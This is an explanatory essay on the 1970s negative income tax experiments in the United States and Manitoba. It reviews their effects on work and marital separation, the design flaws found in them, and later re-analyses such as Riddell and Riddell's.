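| | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked in the year | −9% | −21% | −14% |
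| Weeks worked in the year | −7% | −19% | −14% |
| Chance of working at all in the year | −7% | −19% | −11% |

If husbands worked 7% fewer weeks and 9% fewer hours, their hours in the weeks when they did work fell by only about 2%. The same calculation gives a drop of 2 to 3% for wives and none for single mothers. Some of the periods without work seem to have been long. In the bottom row, the chance of working at all during the year fell about as much as the number of weeks worked, so most of the lost weeks belonged to people who had no job at any time that year.

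Moffitt thought men responded in this way because employers set the hours in most jobs, and a man who wants a 35-hour week often cannot get one. The main exception was overtime, which some men in New Jersey seem to have given up.

Robins, Tuma and Yaeger (1980), in *Effects of SIME/DIME on Changes in Employment Status*, estimated the rates at which people in Seattle and Denver left jobs and found new ones. People offered the guaranteed income left jobs more readily, and in every group they then spent substantially longer out of work. The Heritage Foundation describes the same pattern when it quotes an extra two months out of work for husbands and nearly a year for wives.

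Gaps between jobs don't have to grow very much to produce the falls in hours found in the surveys. Suppose a man's jobs last 80 weeks on average and the gaps between them last 20 weeks. He is in work 80% of the time and, at 40 hours a week, works 1,664 hours a year. If his gaps lengthen to 28 weeks and he still works 40 hours a week when employed, he is in work 74% of the time and works about 1,541 hours a year. That is a fall of 123 hours, or 7%, which is very close to Burtless's average for husbands.

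Most people who stopped working eventually went back. Greenberg and Shroder report that in the Seattle-Denver experiment, the effects on work grew after the first year, shrank as the payments neared their end, and disappeared in the year after the payments stopped. Single mothers were the exception and still worked fewer hours than the control group after the payments ended.

The Gary experiment comes closest to the situation of a displaced worker. Early on, the steel industry, which dominated the city, laid off many people. As the local economy recovered, people in both groups returned to work, but those offered the payments did so more slowly. Moffitt thinks they were probably using the payments like unemployment insurance, while people in the control group, whose ordinary benefits were much smaller, had to take a job sooner.

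Slower returns to work would be less of a worry if people used the time to find better jobs. But Moffitt found no rise in earnings during the experiments. This counts against the idea that people mainly spent the extra weeks searching productively for work, though a few years may be too short for a better job to raise earnings.

He was unsure what policymakers should make of this pattern. The public is less likely to accept men leaving work altogether than men trimming a few hours. But the pattern also means that a small number of men accounted for the fall in work, while most did not change their work at all.

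### What different guarantees and take-back rates revealed

No president proposed a plan quite like any tested in the experiments. To predict the effect of a real proposal, officials needed to know how much of the fall in work came from the size of the guarantee and how much from the take-back rate, so the experiments offered different combinations of the two. Moffitt summarized the results as changes in weekly hours.

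| Change in the plan | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee $20 a week higher (1977 dollars) | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Take-back rate 10 points higher | −0.3 | −1.2 | +0.5 |

Twenty dollars a week was about a sixth of the poverty line for a family of four. A higher guarantee reduced work in every group, most of all among single mothers. A higher take-back rate also reduced work among husbands and wives, but slightly increased it among single mothers. The usual explanation is that the higher rate left these women poorer, and their need to make up the lost income outweighed the lower net pay for each hour worked.

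The Heritage Foundation blames the fall in work on the unconditional money rather than the take-back rate. Moffitt's figures fit that view for single mothers, but for wives the take-back rate also mattered a great deal.

Most of the plans before Congress around 1980 guaranteed about 65% of the poverty line, while the experiments guaranteed about 100% on average. Moffitt calculated that the lower guarantee would shrink the fall in work by about 2 percentage points for husbands, 6 for wives and 11 for single mothers. For single mothers, that is 3.8 hours a week, more than the entire 2.6-hour fall he reports for Seattle-Denver. His figures are midpoints of widely differing estimates, so they are too imprecise to establish what they literally imply, that single mothers on the lower guarantee would not have cut their work at all.

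They are so rough partly because the planners spread the families over too many plans. New Jersey divided 725 families among eight plans, with between 46 and 138 families on each. The effect on precision is easy to work out. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is about

1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much yearly hours vary from person to person, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. Suppose *s* is 900 hours. A comparison of all 725 families with the 632 in the control group has a margin of about 95 hours either way, so a fall of 100 hours would just show up. To isolate the take-back rate, researchers would want to compare plans with the same guarantee, such as the two New Jersey plans that guaranteed 50% of the poverty line and took back 30% and 50% of earnings. Those had 46 and 76 families, which gives a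 margin of about 330 hours. Only an enormous difference would be visible.

Statistical models that pool all the plans can do better than this, but they rely on the assumption that hours change smoothly as the guarantee and the take-back rate change. The results for single mothers in Winnipeg give that assumption little support. On three plans with the same 50% take-back rate, Hum and Simpson found that hours fell by 187 a year with the lowest guarantee, 234 with the middle one and only 35 with the highest. The highest guarantee should have produced the largest fall. In the American experiments, about a fifth of the income and substitution effects that Robins collected were in the opposite direction to what theory predicts.

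Seattle-Denver had enough families to avoid the problem, but its planners split them into 48 groups to test 11 payment plans, several durations and four versions of the job counselling offer. Greenberg and Shroder think this lost much of the benefit of the large sample. The rule that kept the poorest families off the most generous plans also made the plans harder to compare, because families on different plans were not alike from the start. GAO cites an analysis by the experiment's own research institute, which found that simple random assignment might have changed the results for individual plans considerably while leaving the overall average much the same.

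Many families may not have understood the terms of their payments. In the rural experiment, 54% of the participants questioned could not state their guarantee to within 20%, and 23% did not know that the payment shrank when they earned more. Such confusion could hide a real response to the take-back rate. Researchers in the Seattle-Denver experiment also tested how well people understood the rules, but found no link between a family's understanding and how much its members changed their work.

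## Errors in the experiments and what re-analysis finds

Chris Riddell and Craig Riddell, two Canadian economists, went back to the records of the experiments and found errors in the original estimates of the work response. Correcting these errors changes the results in different directions for different families. Single mothers seem to have cut their work less than earlier researchers thought, and some worked more. Couples in Manitoba cut theirs by much more than originally estimated. Riddell and Riddell therefore disagreed with the view, held by economists for decades, that the original estimates were imprecise but basically sound. Munnell (1986), in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*, the proceedings of a conference of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and the Brookings Institution, had described the estimates as "quite robust across sites, populations, and treatments."

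### The assignment rule

In 1969, the economists John Conlisk and Harold Watts set out the rule that steered the poorest families away from the most generous plans. It gave each income band its own mix of plans and its own share of control families. In Seattle and Denver, the mix also varied with race and with how long the payments would last. Families were assigned at random only within each combination of these traits, which Riddell and Riddell call a cell.

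Ignoring the cells can give a badly wrong answer. Among white single mothers on Denver's three-year programme, the second-lowest income band had 30 mothers with the offer and 4 controls, while the highest band had 6 with the offer and 12 controls. If mothers in the lower band worked 500 hours a year, those in the higher band worked 1,500, and the payments had no effect, the mothers with the offer would average 667 hours and the controls 1,250. The payments would seem to have cut work by almost half.

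The error can also go the other way. In a simple comparison from Manitoba, single mothers offered the guaranteed income were 18 percentage points more likely than controls to have worked in 1974, before payments began. When Riddell and Riddell compared mothers within the same income band, the gap shrank to 6 points, which could easily be chance.

The original researchers tried to allow for the rule, but they often adjusted for income, race and programme length separately. That is enough only if, for instance, the difference in hours worked between income bands is the same for every race. Riddell and Riddell instead adjust for each combination of the three.

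The rule also made the plans hard to compare, so researchers relied on statistical models to separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the take-back rate. Munnell reports that the economist Orley Ashenfelter worried at the Boston conference that the estimates mostly reflected what the modellers already believed.

### Unreported earnings

Families in the American experiments reported their own hours and earnings, and those receiving payments had a reason to report too little. If the payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar of reported earnings, a parent who earned $20,000 but reported $18,000 would receive an extra $1,000. A researcher using that report would record a 10% fall in earnings even though the parent had worked as much as before. Control families could not raise an experimental payment this way, though those on ordinary welfare might have hidden earnings for a similar reason.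 If families offered the payments hid more than control families did, the experiments overstated the fall in work.

Greenberg and Halsey (1983), in *Systematic Misreporting and Effects of Income Maintenance Experiments on Work Effort*, used information from employers to check for misreporting in Seattle and Denver. For several groups, the fall in work was smaller than in the interview data. Greenberg, Moffitt and Friedmann (1981), in *Underreporting and experimental effects on work effort*, examined the same problem in Gary.

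Economists disagreed about how much this misreporting mattered for policy. Burtless argued that an hour of unreported work costs taxpayers as much as an hour not worked, since the payment rises by the same amount. Ashenfelter replied that a national programme could check incomes against government records, so people would gain little by hiding them. He also pointed out that the experiments were not designed to study misreporting. They could not show whether people who were unable to hide earnings would report them or actually work less.

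The Manitoba experiment had better safeguards against under-reporting. Families receiving payments sent in their pay stubs every month, and the agency that paid them also completed their tax returns. To hide wages, a worker would have needed the employer's help and risked penalties for tax evasion. Riddell and Riddell therefore consider serious under-reporting very unlikely there.

### Families who left, and families researchers left out

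*The Negative Income Tax experiments of the 1970s* (2024) reports that the Gary experiment began with 1,799 families and ended with 967, a loss of 46%.

Such losses bias the results if different kinds of people leave the two groups. A father who was offered payments but earns too much to receive a cheque gains little from answering the researchers' questions and may drop out, while a father who works less and gets a cheque has a reason to stay. The fathers who remain would then work less than the full group that got the offer, and the payments would appear to reduce work more than they did. If the same kinds of people leave both groups, the comparison stays fair but no longer describes everyone who enrolled.

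Ashenfelter and Mark Plant found in 1990 that couples had not dropped out of the Seattle-Denver experiment at random, which seems to have distorted the results. Riddell and Riddell looked for the same problem at each site by testing whether people who later left had worked different hours before the payments started. They found no difference among Denver couples and little sign of one in Manitoba, and they suspect that the Seattle-Denver problem came from Seattle. In New Jersey, husbands who later dropped out had worked 33 fewer hours in the quarter before payments began, when the average was about 440. The husbands who remained had therefore worked more, on average, than the full group that enrolled, which is a reason to be cautious about the New Jersey results for men.

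Single mothers were more likely to stay in the experiments. By the end of the payments, about 15% had left the American experiments and 20% the Manitoba one, and the same test showed no sign of bias. Among mothers on the three-year plans in Seattle and Denver, most of those who left did so after the payments had stopped. These later departures do not affect estimates for the payment period, but they weaken any claim about what these mothers did afterwards.

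Researchers also excluded some families. The original New Jersey analysis kept only couples who stayed married throughout, answered the first and last interviews, and missed at most five in between, with no more than two in a row. These conditions excluded about half of the enrolled families. The researchers then used only the middle two years of data because they thought families were still adjusting to the payments at the start and preparing to lose them at the end. This removed another third of the observations. The Seattle-Denver final report also dropped couples who left during the first three years, and the public data from Manitoba covers only households that stayed together.

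These choices were normal at the time, but they made inclusion depend partly on what happened to a family after the payments began. Couples under strain may respond to extra money differently from settled ones. Leaving them out makes the response look too small if they cut their work more than settled couples, and too large if they cut it less. Smaller samples also make a real effect harder to distinguish from chance.

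### Why the groups in Seattle and Gary were not alike

A balance test compares the two groups on characteristics that researchers measured before payments began. If random assignment worked, any differences within cells should be small and due to chance. Riddell and Riddell searched the final reports and later papers and found no such tests. The original researchers had noticed that the groups differed before the payments, but attributed this to the assignment rule.

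The differences in Seattle remain after adjusting for the rule, so the rule does not explain them. The table shows how couples offered payments differed from control couples before the payments started, with the sample average in brackets. The figures come from Riddell and Riddell.

| Monthly figures before payments | Seattle | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Husbands' earnings | −$159 ($392) | −$6 ($470) |
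| Wives' earnings | −$47 ($86) | +$3 ($83) |
| Husbands' hours | −3 (124) | −4 (151) |
| Wives' hours | −6 (43) | +2 (41) |

Seattle couples with the offer were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be on welfare, where the average was 9%. In the nine months before they could receive any payments, Seattle single mothers offered the three-year programme worked about 12 fewer hours a month than the controls.

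In Gary the imbalance favoured the families offered a guaranteed income. Husbands in these families were 6 percentage points more likely to have a job than control husbands, and single mothers were 10 to 13 points less likely to be on welfare than their control counterparts. If the husbands' advantage lasted, it would have hidden part of any fall in their work.

Riddell and Riddell think the cause was probably a combination of staggered enrolment and mass layoffs. Boeing, which dominated Seattle's economy, cut its workforce from 80,400 to 37,200 between early 1970 and October 1971. Unemployment in the city reached about 14% in 1971, roughly three times the national rate. All the control families entered the experiment in December 1970. Families with the offer entered over a year, and half the couples among them joined between August and October 1971, when the slump was near its worst.

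In Gary, the steel mills began large layoffs in June 1971. *The New York Times* reported that about 25,000 people were likely to be out of work in a city of 175,000. The mills laid off their newest workers first, which hit Black workers, and therefore the experiment's all-Black sample, especially hard. The treatment and control groups both enrolled gradually, but the share that enrolled before the layoffs differed between them by 14 percentage points.

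Denver also enrolled its groups at different times, but it had no comparable slump, and its groups were balanced.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The Seattle comparison covers the same nine months of 1970 for both groups, so the researchers were not simply observing one group later in the slump. The layoffs must have affected the comparison by changing who joined, perhaps because families who enrolled late had already been struggling. Oddly, Seattle husbands with the offer earned 40% less than the average while working nearly the same hours. Some may have moved to worse-paid jobs, but a gap that large could also mean the earnings data differ in quality between the groups. Either problem would make the Seattle comparison unreliable.

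### Single mothers

The older reviews agreed that single mothers cut back on work. In the 2021 version of their 2024 study, Riddell and Riddell examined Seattle, Denver, Gary and Manitoba separately and found no convincing evidence that single mothers worked less overall at any of the four sites.

In Seattle's three-year programme, mothers with the offer worked almost 20 hours a month less than controls while the payments lasted. But 12 of those hours were missing before the payments began. To remove the earlier gap, Riddell and Riddell compared how much each group changed:

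effect = (offer group during − offer group before) − (control group during − control group before)

This reduced the fall in hours worked to under 8 hours a month. Most of the remaining fall came from Black mothers in one income band, whose hours had been moving differently from the control group's even before the experiment. Without them, the fall was 2 hours a month.

Neither figure is statistically significant, but neither rules out a real response. The margin of error for the 8-hour estimate runs from a fall of 22 hours to a rise of 7. In the five-year programme, mothers with the offer worked about 7 hours a month more than controls before the payments and 12 hours less during them. Riddell and Riddell see signs of a real fall among the white mothers, but the programme had only 199 mothers of both races, too few to be sure.

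Gary has too little data from before the payments to use the same method. Riddell and Riddell estimate that mothers offered the payments worked 1.3 fewer hours. This figure is probably weekly, which would make the reduction about 67 hours a year, but they treat it as monthly and report about 15. The average mother in their data worked 7 hours and earned $80 a month. If those hours were monthly too, she would have been paid almost $12 an hour when the federal minimum wage was $1.60. Mothers offered the payments were already working 1 to 2 hours less before the experiment, so the payments may not have caused any of the reduction.

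In Denver, where the groups were balanced, mothers offered the payments worked about 65 fewer hours a year than those who were not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Riddell and Riddell then separated mothers who had been on welfare in every month before the payments from the other mothers, whom they call workers. This split preserves the random assignment because it uses only what the mothers did beforehand.

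| Denver single mothers | Average hours a month before | Change with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers (482) | 120 | −10 |
| On welfare every month (337) | 40 | +14 |

Theory predicts these opposite responses. Almost all of the increase in work came from plans with take-back rates below the 67% of ordinary welfare. Mothers who had been on welfare worked 20 more hours a month where the take-back rate averaged 54%, but only 5 more where it averaged 70%, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

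The results for workers fit the theory less well. Their hours should have fallen less on plans with a lower take-back rate, but the estimated fall is slightly larger on those plans, at 13 hours against 9. The difference is well within the margin of error. The fall among workers is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

The largest gain was in Manitoba, where single mothers offered the guaranteed income worked about 210 more hours a year than controls, an increase of 34% over their earlier hours, and were 14 percentage points more likely to have a job. Payment records, a separate source, show nearly the same rise in employment. The experimental plans reduced payments by an average of 57% of earnings, far less than Manitoba's welfare programme did, so the offer increased the financial gain from taking a job more than it did in Denver.

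Hum and Simpson reported a fall for single mothers, but their figure also included single women without children.

The estimated gain of 210 hours is uncertain. It is based on 126 mothers, of whom only about 40 were controls, and the margin of error runs from roughly no gain to 450 hours. The mothers with the offer had also worked about 60 hours a year more than the controls before the experiment began. That difference could be due to chance, but it is not subtracted from the estimate. Subtracting it would leave a gain of about 150 hours.

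Cheap childcare may also have helped mothers take jobs. Manitoba introduced subsidies in September 1974, and places in licensed group centres rose from 374 that year to 4,814 in 1978. Both groups could use the subsidised childcare, so the comparison remains fair. But a guaranteed income might not lead as many mothers to take jobs in a place where they could not find childcare.

### The Manitoba archive

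Advocates of basic income have often cited Hum and Simpson's finding that Mincome reduced work by only 1% for men and 3% for wives. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce those figures for their 2025 study of couples. The original data and computer code are unavailable, and the sample sizes do not match the official files.

According to those files, the Winnipeg experiment had 325 couples with the offer and 181 control couples who stayed together. Hum and Simpson reported 302 with the offer and 348 controls. The experiment was supposed to have fewer controls than families with the offer, so the figure of 348 is suspicious.

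Riddell and Riddell found a possible cause. The public file also contains 195 couples who passed the first screening but never joined the experiment. Their hours should be coded as missing, but the file lists them as zero. Adding these couples to the real controls gives 376 couples, close to the 348 that Hum and Simpson reported. Counting them as controls without jobs would lower the control group's average hours and hide a fall in work.

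This mistake cannot explain the old result by itself, because its effect would have been too large. Control husbands in the public file worked about 505 hours in each four-month period. If the extra controls in Hum and Simpson's sample had all been zeros, the average would have dropped to about 263, and the payments would have seemed to raise husbands' work by some 600 hours a year. Hum and Simpson instead found a fall of 17 hours. Some other difference must have offset the error, or the error affected only part of their sample. They had also combined husbands with single men, so their estimate was not for husbands alone.

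To build a better sample, Riddell and Riddell went through the paper records in Canada's national archives. They added 95 couples whom the public file leaves out because the household had split up or changed in some other way, and 220 from an extra group that Mincome had recruited about a year into the experiment. Nobody had digitized these families' data before. This raised the number of couples from 506 to 821. Fewer than 20 of the households that should have been in both the archive and the public file failed to match.

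The main result for wives holds with or without the new data. Wives offered the guaranteed income worked 145 fewer hours a year than controls in the public file alone, and 144 fewer in the full sample. Husbands worked 90 fewer hours in the public file, a difference that could be due to chance, and 123 fewer in the full sample, which is statistically significant. So even the data that has been public since the 1980s contradicts the old finding that Mincome couples barely changed how much they worked.

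### Couples in three experiments

For New Jersey, Riddell and Riddell restored the families that earlier researchers had dropped and used all three years of data. They also re-estimated the results for Denver, but left out Seattle and Gary because both had failed the balance tests. The table shows the effects of the offer on couples.

| | Wives' hours a year | Wives with a job | Husbands' hours a year | Husbands with a job |
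|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | −101 (−21%) | −6 points | −173 (−10%) | −5 points |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg) | −144 (−26%) | −7 points | −123 (−8%) | −5 points |
| New Jersey-Pennsylvania | −86 (−36%) | −5 points | −43 (−2%) | −1 point |

Only the figures for New Jersey husbands are too small to distinguish from chance. (Riddell and Riddell print their annual fall as 35 hours, but the quarterly estimate of 10.8 hours comes to 43.)

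In the New Jersey experiment, husbands at the Pennsylvania site cut their hours by 9%, about as much as those in Denver and Manitoba, but husbands' hours did not fall at the two larger New Jersey sites. New Jersey's unusually generous welfare for couples might have reduced work in the control group too, which would have concealed an effect of the payments. But the Pennsylvania result comes from only 302 men, and with several sites, one may stand out by chance.

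Riddell and Riddell conclude that the experiments reduced work far more than economists now believe. They are right about Manitoba, and right to reject the common summary that only Seattle-Denver showed a clear effect, but their claim is weaker for the American averages. A simple average of the three experiments in the table gives a fall of about 113 hours for husbands and 110 for wives, and both figures lie between the older averages of Robins and Burtless. The re-analysis mostly makes those older averages more credible, because it found similar falls where earlier researchers had seen little or nothing.

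As in the original studies, the percentages for wives look large because few of them had jobs. In New Jersey, where 85% of wives had no job before the payments, the 36% fall in hours was less than two hours a week. In all three experiments, between five and seven wives in every hundred were out of work because of the offer.

The percentages also depend on which average the fall in hours is divided by. Riddell and Riddell seem to have used average hours before the experiment for Denver and New Jersey, but the control group's hours during the experiment for Manitoba. They mention an older estimate for Seattle and Denver combined that also put the fall among wives at 101 hours, but gave a smaller percentage, 14%, because it used a higher average. Hours are therefore easier to compare across the experiments than percentages.

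Leaving out Seattle matters less for couples than for single mothers. In the Seattle-Denver final report, work fell by 123 hours for husbands and 100 for wives in Seattle, compared with 150 and 103 in Denver. If the poor match between the Seattle groups had greatly exaggerated the response of couples, the falls should have been larger in Seattle. The rise in marital break-ups, however, appears in Seattle but not in Denver.

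Misreporting remains a problem because the new estimates also rely on what couples told interviewers. The true falls in hours in Denver may be smaller than the table shows, as Greenberg and Halsey's employer data suggested for several groups. Manitoba provides a partial check. Families there knew that the agency saw their pay stubs and tax returns, so they had less reason to hide work from its interviewers. Yet husbands' hours fell by nearly as large a percentage as in Denver, and wives' hours fell by a larger percentage. Hidden earnings are therefore unlikely to account for most of the fall in couples' work.

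## Whether guaranteed income broke up marriages

Couples in Seattle and Denver who were offered a guaranteed income worked less and seemed to separate more often. The finding about separation, by the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld, troubled senators in 1978. Economists have disputed it since the 1980s.

### Why payments could steady a marriage or end it

Hannan, Tuma and Groeneveld reasoned that a guaranteed income would affect a marriage in two ways. More money eases the strain of being poor, which should help a couple stay together. They called this the income effect, which is different from the income effect on work. But if a wife could keep some of the money after leaving, she might be able to afford to go. They called this the independence effect.

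Neither effect is certain. At the Boston conference whose papers Munnell edited, University of Wisconsin economist Glen Cain pointed out that money can also pay for a divorce a couple already wants. Outside the experiments, Hoffman and Duncan (1995) found in *The Effect of Incomes, Wages, and AFDC Benefits on Marital Disruption* that divorce was less likely when the husband earned more, and that welfare benefits had a relatively small effect on it. Men who earn more may also differ in other ways that make their marriages last.

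The strength of the independence effect depends on how much a wife could get without the plan. In 1971 ordinary welfare in Seattle and Denver guaranteed about $3,200 a year to a mother with two children and gave couples almost nothing. The least generous experimental plans guaranteed a couple with two children $3,800, and the mother $3,200 if she left with the children. The most generous plans guaranteed the couple $5,600 and the mother $4,600.

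Suppose the husband earns $4,000, the wife has no job and the plan reduces payments by 70 cents for each dollar earned. If they separate, he earns too much to receive a payment of his own and gives her no money.

| | Family income together | Wife and children apart | Husband apart | Combined gain from separating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare only | $4,000 | $3,200 | $4,000 | $3,200 |
| $3,800 guarantee | $5,000 | $3,200 | $4,000 | $2,200 |
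| $5,600 guarantee | $6,800 | $4,600 | $4,000 | $1,800 |

Separating raises the couple's combined income in every row because the father keeps his pay while the mother's payment goes up, as *Should Families Be Protected from AFDC-UP* (Schram and Wiseman 1988) explains. But the $3,800 plan makes separating less attractive than it was under welfare, because the wife gets no more by leaving than welfare would have paid her, and the family has $1,000 more than before if she stays. The $5,600 plan could make separating more or less attractive, since it adds $2,800 to the family's income but also lets her leave with $1,400 more than before.

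David Ellwood, a poverty researcher at Harvard, thought the generous plans should have been expected to break up marriages. He argued that two-parent families are seldom poor for long, while single mothers often are, so a guarantee is worth more to a woman who separates than to one who stays.

### The original estimates

The experiment's final report compared how quickly couples separated during the first three years. Among control couples who stayed in the study, 16% of white, 24% of Black and 20% of Mexican-American couples separated in that time. The table shows how much higher or lower the rate was for couples offered payments, as reported by Cain and Wissoker.

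| | White | Black | Mexican-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year plans | +10% | +16% | +1% |
| Five-year plans | +53% | +57% | +1% |
| Five-year plans, $3,800 guarantee | +82% | +60% | +30% |
| Five-year plans, $5,600 guarantee | +14% | +20% | −34% |

The "40 to 60 percent" increase in the final report thus describes white and Black couples on the five-year plans. More than two thirds of the couples were on three-year plans, where the increase was much smaller.

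The results by guarantee level were stranger. The separation rate rose most among couples on the $3,800 plans, who should have had less reason to separate than control couples. The $5,600 plans had little effect, even though they gave a wife who left far more than welfare did.

Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan (1980), in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, took this as a sign that the experimental payments differed from welfare in ways other than the amount. Tuma later described some of these differences. Staff explained the rules to families at the start and again a year later. A wife who left her husband only had to keep mailing in the same monthly form, and the money came promptly, whereas applying for welfare took time and could be embarrassing. A payment of $3,200 from the experiment might therefore have made leaving easier than $3,200 from welfare. The researchers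 suggested that on the generous plans, the extra income steadied marriages enough to offset the greater ease of leaving.

Cain and Wissoker doubted that such differences could explain a lasting rise. A mother who knew little about welfare, or dreaded applying, might delay leaving for some weeks or months, but she was unlikely to stay married for good for those reasons. Many mothers already on welfare also turned down experimental plans that paid more because they feared losing Medicaid or housing subsidies, which suggests that the stigma of welfare was not overwhelming. The pattern may be due to chance, since the couples were spread over so many plans that separations were too rare to compare the plans reliably.

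### Cain and Wissoker's objections

The original analysis treated all couples offered payments as one group, although most had also been offered job counselling and subsidised training. Only 518 had been offered payments alone. Cain and Douglas Wissoker analysed the two groups separately because training might steady a marriage by raising the husband's earnings, or weaken it by making the wife less dependent on him. They also left out childless couples, about a tenth of the sample, because a wife without children could not have claimed welfare after separating.

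When they then used every year of data instead of the first three, couples offered payments alone separated at a rate 14% higher than the control group's, or about 5.7% a year compared with 5%. That difference could be due to chance. If it were real and lasted, 444 of every 1,000 couples offered payments alone would have separated after ten years, compared with 401 in the control group.

Attrition probably exaggerated even this difference. About 20% of control couples dropped out, but only 12% of couples offered payments. A wife on one of the plans had good reason to stay in the study after a separation, because her payment would rise, while a control wife gained nothing by staying. The researchers were therefore more likely to miss separations in the control group. Cain and Wissoker assumed that control couples who dropped out separated at a rate 25% higher than those who stayed, and that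 dropouts from the payment plans separated at half the rate of those who stayed. These assumptions reduced the 14% difference to 4 or 5%. The direction of the correction is plausible, but its size is a guess, because nobody observed what happened to the couples who dropped out.

The experiment also counted a separation once it had lasted about a month and one partner had signed a statement. Couples offered payments reported changes every month and control couples every four months, so a short separation was easier to miss in the control group. Couples offered payments were also more likely to get back together, but the original analysis stopped following a marriage at its first separation. When Cain and Wissoker allowed for reunions in *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, the apparent effect of the payments weakened further.

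Their last objection was that the original researchers' measure rose when couples separated sooner. The researchers had divided the number of separations by the number of years that couples were at risk of separating. Suppose that 20 of every 100 couples in each group separate within three years. If the 20 in the payment group separate on the first day, their group contributes 240 years of marriage, and its rate is 8.3% a year. If the 20 in the control group separate on the last day, their group contributes 300 years, and its rate is 6.7%. The first rate is 25% higher, although the same number of marriages ended. A temporary payment could produce a milder version of this pattern, because a wife who already meant to leave would be better off leaving while the payments lasted.

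Cain and Wissoker found that separations among couples on the plans became less frequent over time. When they allowed for this, the difference between the groups mostly disappeared by the fifth year. But their estimate of the decline was very imprecise, so it is weak evidence that the payments only made separations happen sooner.

They also could not explain why couples offered both payments and training separated so much more often. Even after the correction for attrition, the rate for this group was 27 to 36% higher than the control group's, and for Black couples it was 64 to 74% higher. Training alone had little effect. Schram and Wiseman note that the training and counselling had unexpectedly lowered participants' earnings, perhaps by encouraging them to pass up available jobs for overambitious plans, and low earnings are associated with break-ups. They also thought this result deserved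 more attention than Cain gave it, because real programmes often combine cash with job training. A programme for displaced workers might well do the same.

### Tuma's reply and Keeley's estimate

Cain presented an early version of the re-analysis at the Boston conference, where Tuma replied for the original team. She argued that Cain had divided the couples into groups too small to show anything but a very large effect. Among white or Black couples, the analysis could not distinguish a rise in breakups of less than about 40% from no rise at all. Cain estimated that payments alone raised breakups by 17% for white couples and 31% for Black couples, increases that Tuma thought were too large to dismiss.

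She also defended the emphasis on the five-year plans by comparing plan length to the dose of a drug. If a strong dose has a clear effect and a weak dose has a smaller one in the same direction, researchers usually conclude that the drug works. The comparison is reasonable if longer plans have a larger effect, but Cain and Wissoker found no such difference when they used all the years of data.

Tuma's best evidence came from adding the New Jersey couples to enlarge the sample. In the combined data, marital breakup increased by 25 to 35% for white, Black and Hispanic couples, and each increase was statistically significant. Riddell and Riddell later found problems with the New Jersey records of marital status and decided not to use them, so this result is less secure than it once looked.

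Ellwood agreed with Tuma that analyzing the couples offered training separately needlessly shrank an already small sample. But he did not accept her conclusion either, because the results differed so much between groups. Among Black couples offered only payments, for example, separations fell in Seattle and rose in Denver. He thought the payments had certainly not made marriages more stable and might have weakened them, but that the data could not show by how much.

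Riddell and Riddell report that the economist Michael Keeley analyzed the Seattle-Denver data by another method in 1987 and also found a sizeable rise in divorce. Like everyone else in the dispute, Keeley combined the data from the two cities.

### Seattle and Denver apart

In 2025, Riddell and Riddell analyzed each city separately and added the Winnipeg couples from the Manitoba experiment. They measured the share of couples who separated at least once after the experiment began.

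| | Control couples who separated | Change with the offer | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle and Denver combined | 24% | +4 points | 0 to +7 |
| Seattle | 21% | +7 points | +2 to +12 |
| Denver | 27% | +1.5 points | −3 to +6 |
| Manitoba (Winnipeg) | 25% | −2 points | −7 to +4 |

They attribute the old finding entirely to Seattle, where couples offered payments were already poorer than control couples before payments began and so may have been more likely to separate anyway. The figures fit this explanation. Couples offered payments separated about equally often in the two cities (28% in Seattle and 29% in Denver), and Seattle shows a rise because its control couples separated less often than Denver's.

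But the gap between the two estimates, about 5 points, is small enough to be due to chance. The couples in the two cities also differed. About a third of the Denver couples were Mexican-American, a group in which the original researchers had found no overall rise, while Seattle's couples were all white or Black. So even if the payments had the same effect on white and Black couples in both cities, the average effect in Denver would have been lower. Results by race would help to settle this, but Riddell and Riddell do not report them.

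Seattle failed its balance test, which suggests it should be left out. Without it, the remaining evidence suggests little or no effect. The average of the Denver and Manitoba estimates is almost exactly zero, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. That rules out anything like the famous 40 to 60% increase for couples as a whole, which would have meant a rise of at least 8 points, but a rise of two or three points is still possible.

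### Marriages in Manitoba

The Manitoba researchers also asked husbands and wives about their marriages, once before random assignment and again about two years into the payments. Riddell and Riddell recovered the answers from the archives, and the table shows those from the second round.

| | Wives in control group | Wives' change with the offer | Husbands in control group | Husbands' change with the offer |
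|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with the marriage | 75% | +12 points | 85% | +7 points |
| Satisfied with partner's help around the house | 57% | +16 points | 83% | +7 points |
| Agree with partner about housework | 44% | +12 points | 51% | +4 points |

All three differences for wives are statistically significant. Those for husbands are weaker, and the last could easily be chance.

The payments seem to have prevented a decline in wives' marital satisfaction more than they raised it. Among control wives, the share who were happy with their marriages fell from 87% before the experiment to 75% two years later. Among wives offered the payments, it stayed near 88%. Inflation was high at the time, and a guaranteed income may have spared some couples arguments about money, though the survey cannot confirm that. Both spouses were working fewer paid hours, but the survey also cannot show whether husbands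 did more housework, because its questions covered agreement and satisfaction, not how spouses spent their time.

Only about 500 wives and 500 husbands, out of 821 couples, answered these questions the second time, so uneven dropout between the groups could have biased the comparison. The two groups had given similar answers before the payments began, which is reassuring but does not rule out bias.

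Riddell and Riddell suggest that happier marriages might eventually lead to fewer separations. In their data, wives who were happy at the start were 7 percentage points less likely to separate during the experiment. But if the payments made 12 more wives in every hundred happy, and each became 7 points less likely to separate, separations would fall by less than one per hundred couples, a change the experiment was far too small to detect.

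### Harm or escape

Whether more separations count against a guaranteed income depends on which marriages end, though both sides of the 1978 debate assumed that they did. A count of separations treats a wife who leaves a violent husband the same as a couple who would have been happy again in a year. For the wife, the independence effect is a benefit of the policy.

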